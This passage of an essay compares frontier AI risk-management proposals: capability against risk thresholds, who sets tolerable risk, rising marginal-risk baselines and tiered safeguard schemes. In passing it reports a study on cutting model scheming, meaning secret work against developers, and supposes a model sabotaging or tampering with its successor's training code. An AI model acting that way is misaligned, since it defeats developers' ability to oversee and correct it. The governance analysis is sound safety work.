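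Koessler and colleagues still want risk thresholds because capability thresholds for different dangers have no common unit. A developer may therefore accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Setting a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a developer to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable. Capability thresholds can be too strict as well as too lax. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a disaster, and paid less attention to how likely that was.

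*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), makes the same criticism two years later. When developers use capability as a proxy for risk, they tend to neglect outside conditions such as the number and skill of attackers. They then find it harder to justify a particular safeguard, because they haven't tied it to a specific accident. Some risks, such as those to fundamental rights, don't show up in a model's test performance.

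An unreliable risk estimate can still be useful. Koessler and colleagues suggest that if a model's estimated risk exceeds the limit, the developer could run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, perhaps giving them the power to veto the release. This seems sensible, because an estimate that could be off by a factor of ten can justify review by someone else even though it is a poor reason to ban a model.

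### The case for judging each use

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, who write mainly about military uses of AI, argue that capability tests can't establish safety. Engineers call a system safe when it doesn't harm its surroundings, so Khlaaf and Myers West think nobody can assess a model's safety without knowing its surroundings. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and they have no test for vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on general puzzles is weak evidence of how often it would mistake a civilian lorry for a military one.

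Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case". An early Google DeepMind framework described using a safety case to set a target for its safeguards. In safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, engineers derive a target from that, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets the target. If a developer writes the target and the safety case together, it can choose a target it already meets.

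Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is very strong for harm that comes from a model failing at its job, and it explains why a chatbot has no safety integrity level of its own. It is weaker for stolen weights, because a thief chooses the context of use after every assessment is over. They reply that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime, and they treat fears about what models might do on their own as speculative. That view was easier to defend in April 2025 than in August 2026, when Anthropic cited actual cybersecurity incidents as it raised its risk rating for misaligned models.

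### Who decides what is tolerable?

Khlaaf and Myers West base much of their case on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. He did suggest an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, because that was roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. But he saw that choosing a limit also involves values. An accident might disable one person for a year or 365 people for a day each. The total is the same, but many people would think the first accident worse, and no measurement can show whether they are right.

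Hardly anyone in this debate thinks companies should have the final say on risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define them. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts in Oxford, recommends leaving the decision to governments and public deliberation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators set the limit through a democratic process, as the US aviation regulator does for airliners.

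The main disagreement is about what to do until governments act. Campos and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, want developers to consult the public and state a limit on risk now. A company without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't tell what level. Khlaaf and Myers West object to developers setting the limit, because that lets people with a financial interest in AI decide how many deaths are acceptable.

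Feakins and colleagues give an example of how such decisions already happen. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that a training method had reduced scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept the remaining scheming. Nobody outside the company had a say in whether that level is tolerable. A published limit would at least give the public something to object to, though a company's limit could also become the norm just because it came first.

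A government setting the limit would find little agreement on how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Regulators can also weigh risks against benefits. Shipping regulators borrowed a ratio from aviation, based on airlines' revenues, to estimate how much benefit outweighs the risk of one death. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since the value of a scientific discovery may never appear in the developer's revenue. Caputo and colleagues would leave benefits out of the tiers until someone can measure them better.

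### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many developers consider only marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline, instead of total risk. This is often reasonable, since cyberattacks predate chatbots and a developer shouldn't be held responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, as long as developers express the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be a disaster, but the same percentage rise for shark attacks might mean less than one additional death.

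The difficulty is choosing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list developers who compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or their competitors' models. If the baseline includes recent models, it rises with every release. Ziosi and colleagues call the result a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows unnoticed.

Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack was 1% in 2023, and that no developer may release a model that raises the chance more than a tenth above the baseline. Suppose also that every developer goes right up to the limit and that attackers always use the most helpful model.

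| Models released | Chance of an attack if the baseline stays at 2023 | If the baseline is the newest model on the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 6.7% |

Five companies that each release two models a year would reach the last row in two years. All twenty releases would have complied with the rule, though nobody would have decided that a 6.7% chance was acceptable. With an absolute limit of 0.1 percentage points per release, the chance would still rise, but more slowly, reaching 3% after twenty models.

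European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe, so the baseline risk cannot rise. AI developers who allow a small increase in risk each time make the comparison without this requirement, so their baseline can rise with each new system.

A fixed baseline, however, can lead a developer to withhold a useful product when anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, which protects almost nobody. Anthropic accepted this drawback when it fixed its baseline for weapons at the online resources of 2023. It would be worse to let developers count not only existing models but also those they expect from competitors, because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, each company could then justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will. A developer could avoid much of this by reporting both the risk its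 model adds and the total risk once the model is released, with a limit on each. The limit on total risk would have to apply to the whole industry, so no company could set it alone.

### Schemes that combine capability and risk

Several proposals use both capability and estimated risk. The earliest of those compared here came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. In 2023 it adopted the names of Anthropic's levels and added duties to governments. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the tiers of the EU's Code of Practice. Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, suggest building on the levels that developers already have.

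| Scheme | What puts a model in a tier | What follows | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Computing power and capability | Registration and audits, then approved limits on risk, then a formal proof of safety | How to prove that a model is safe |
| Caputo and colleagues | Expected harm, or else scenarios, or else capability | Safeguards that move the model to a lower tier, or no release | Who sets the tiers, and which estimates are good enough |
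| Campos and colleagues | A test score linked to a stated risk limit | A required level of safeguards, or a halt to development | How to link scores to harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability levels that the developer defines in advance | Safeguards, and no release until the risks are acceptable | How much risk is acceptable, which developers decide |
| Feakins and colleagues | The developer's existing capability levels | Requirements from an industry standard for each hazard | The standards, which nobody has written |

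Campos and colleagues come closest to the way engineers work out a SIL. They start from a risk limit and derive pairs of measurements, one for the danger and one for the safeguards. In their fictional example, a model that solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs protection at RAND's security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. As in the example of the criminal groups, any two of the capability score, the security level and the risk limit determine the third. They note that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so holding back capability is mostly the only way to stay within the limit.

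To find the right score, Campos and colleagues would survey experts, who might be asked which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it made a criminal group 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. They admit that linking scores to harm this way is still hard. The fictional pair also covers only theft of the model's weights. Customers can misuse a model even if its weights are secure, so the framework calls for separate measures of deployment safeguards, such as the number of jailbroken conversations a month.

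*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Caputo and colleagues would estimate expected harm wherever they can, and think cybersecurity is a good place to start. Attacks are common, many are reported, and minor damage will probably come before major damage. Where harm can't be estimated, they would describe harmful scenarios and grade a model by how much of a scenario has come true. They would grade a model by capability only where scenarios fail too. They find it hard to estimate how severe a loss of control over AI would be, so their scheme would probably rely on its weaker methods for some of the worst dangers.

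They partly make up for this with safety buffers, which grow with the measurement error and the tier. For instance, if a tier begins at a 1% yearly risk and the estimate could be three times too low, a model should enter the tier at an estimate of 0.33%. They would also regrade a model after release if, say, a skilled new terrorist group appeared or someone published a new jailbreak. A model could therefore move up a tier while its weights stayed the same, which can't happen under a pure capability scheme.

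The EU Code's "systemic risk tiers" are less about risk than their name suggests. For example, a template that METR wrote for developers defines an unacceptable tier for cyber offence by a model's ability to carry out sophisticated attacks on its own. The Code also requires developers to estimate the risks, which goes further than current practice. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, developers typically only compare test results with capability thresholds. But the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", so a developer can comply without giving a probability.

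Developers who sign the Code have to justify their tiers, describe the safeguards for each, and forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They also commit to basing decisions about development, release and use on whether the risks are acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide how much risk to accept, but that fixing the criteria in advance keeps them from relaxing them when a release is due. Developers may still revise the whole framework, provided they record how and why. The Code also calls for a safety margin to allow for weak tests and for safeguards that attackers get round, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out.

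The Future of Life Institute would give governments much more power. One trigger for its third level is 10²⁶ operations of training. At that level, every country where people can use the model would have to approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. Anthropic says that training most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more computing power than that trigger, so the separate capability trigger would have to catch them. At the fourth level, the developer would have to prove mathematically that the model meets its specifications, including alignment with human values. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can cope with general-purpose neural networks. Even with better methods, someone would first have to define human values precisely enough for a proof.

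Feakins and colleagues make the most modest proposal, which is an industry standard for each hazard, such as help with chemical weapons. Each standard would state what a developer must do at each level, as ISO 26262 does for carmakers. Companies would no longer invent their own requirements, and buyers could compare companies. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing doubts about safety integrity levels, as well as a difficulty with extreme harm. If a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, multiplying probability by severity seems to give an infinite risk. They recommend the British rule that a company must reduce risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Developers can eventually stop under this rule when the harm is ordinary, but if the harm really is infinite, no effort to prevent it is disproportionate.

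These schemes also leave open how to combine different risks into one decision. Ziosi and colleagues ask whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, or whether a developer may offset it by reducing another risk. In some industries, a company may accept a new danger if it has removed an equal or greater one elsewhere. That approach seems hard to apply when one risk is a chemical attack and the other is discrimination in hiring.

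### One model in three deployments

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A developer has a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than most professionals. The developer offers it to the public with filters, and 100 million people use it to chat. Another 200 vetted security teams get the same model without filters. The developer also lets 500 of its own employees have the model change its successor's training code without anyone's approval.

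Safeguards run from level 1 to level 4, the strictest. Under the capability rule, a model with this ability needs level 3. The use rule starts at level 1 and adds one level, up to level 4, for each of four conditions the deployment meets: the model has more than a million users, anyone can sign up, it acts without approval, and important work depends on it. The combined rule takes the capability level as a minimum and adds one level if the deployment meets at least two of the four conditions.

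| Deployment | Capability alone | Use alone | Capability as a minimum, raised by deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Vetted security teams | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Inside the developer | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Setting tiers by capability alone puts all three deployments at the same level. That works for protection against theft, because a thief would get the same weights in each case, but not for the other risks. A level 3 designed for the vetted security teams would be too weak for 100 million unvetted users and for a model that rewrites training code, while a level 3 designed for the public would include filters that keep the security teams from doing the work the developer vetted them for.

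Setting tiers by use alone would give far too little protection to the model held by the vetted teams. They have its most dangerous form, but it would get only the most basic protection because so few people have access. A thief who stole it could give it to anyone. The rule would also assign level 3 to a public chatbot that could only suggest names for pets.

The combined rule ranks the three deployments sensibly, but to choose safeguards, the developer would also have to look at which conditions raised the level. The public version and the internal one both need level 4, for different reasons. Filtering customers' requests does nothing to stop a model from tampering with its successor, and limiting what the model can change does little to stop a customer who wants to break into a bank. The developer would also need to know how people use the model internally, and Ziosi and colleagues report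 that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about public releases.

An accurate risk estimate would make all these rules unnecessary because it would already account for the model's capabilities, users and permissions. For the public version, the developer could begin to estimate the risk from the number of attackers and tests of the filters. For the internal version, it would have to estimate the probability of sabotage by a model that may never have attempted it, which is much harder than checking the model's capabilities and permissions.

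The combined rule still gets one common case wrong. An ordinary chatbot with no dangerous abilities and a billion users would start at level 1 and rise only to level 2, however badly it answered people in a mental health crisis. To protect people in crisis, the rule would have to let a deployment add more than one level, or the developer would need a separate limit on how often the chatbot may answer them badly.
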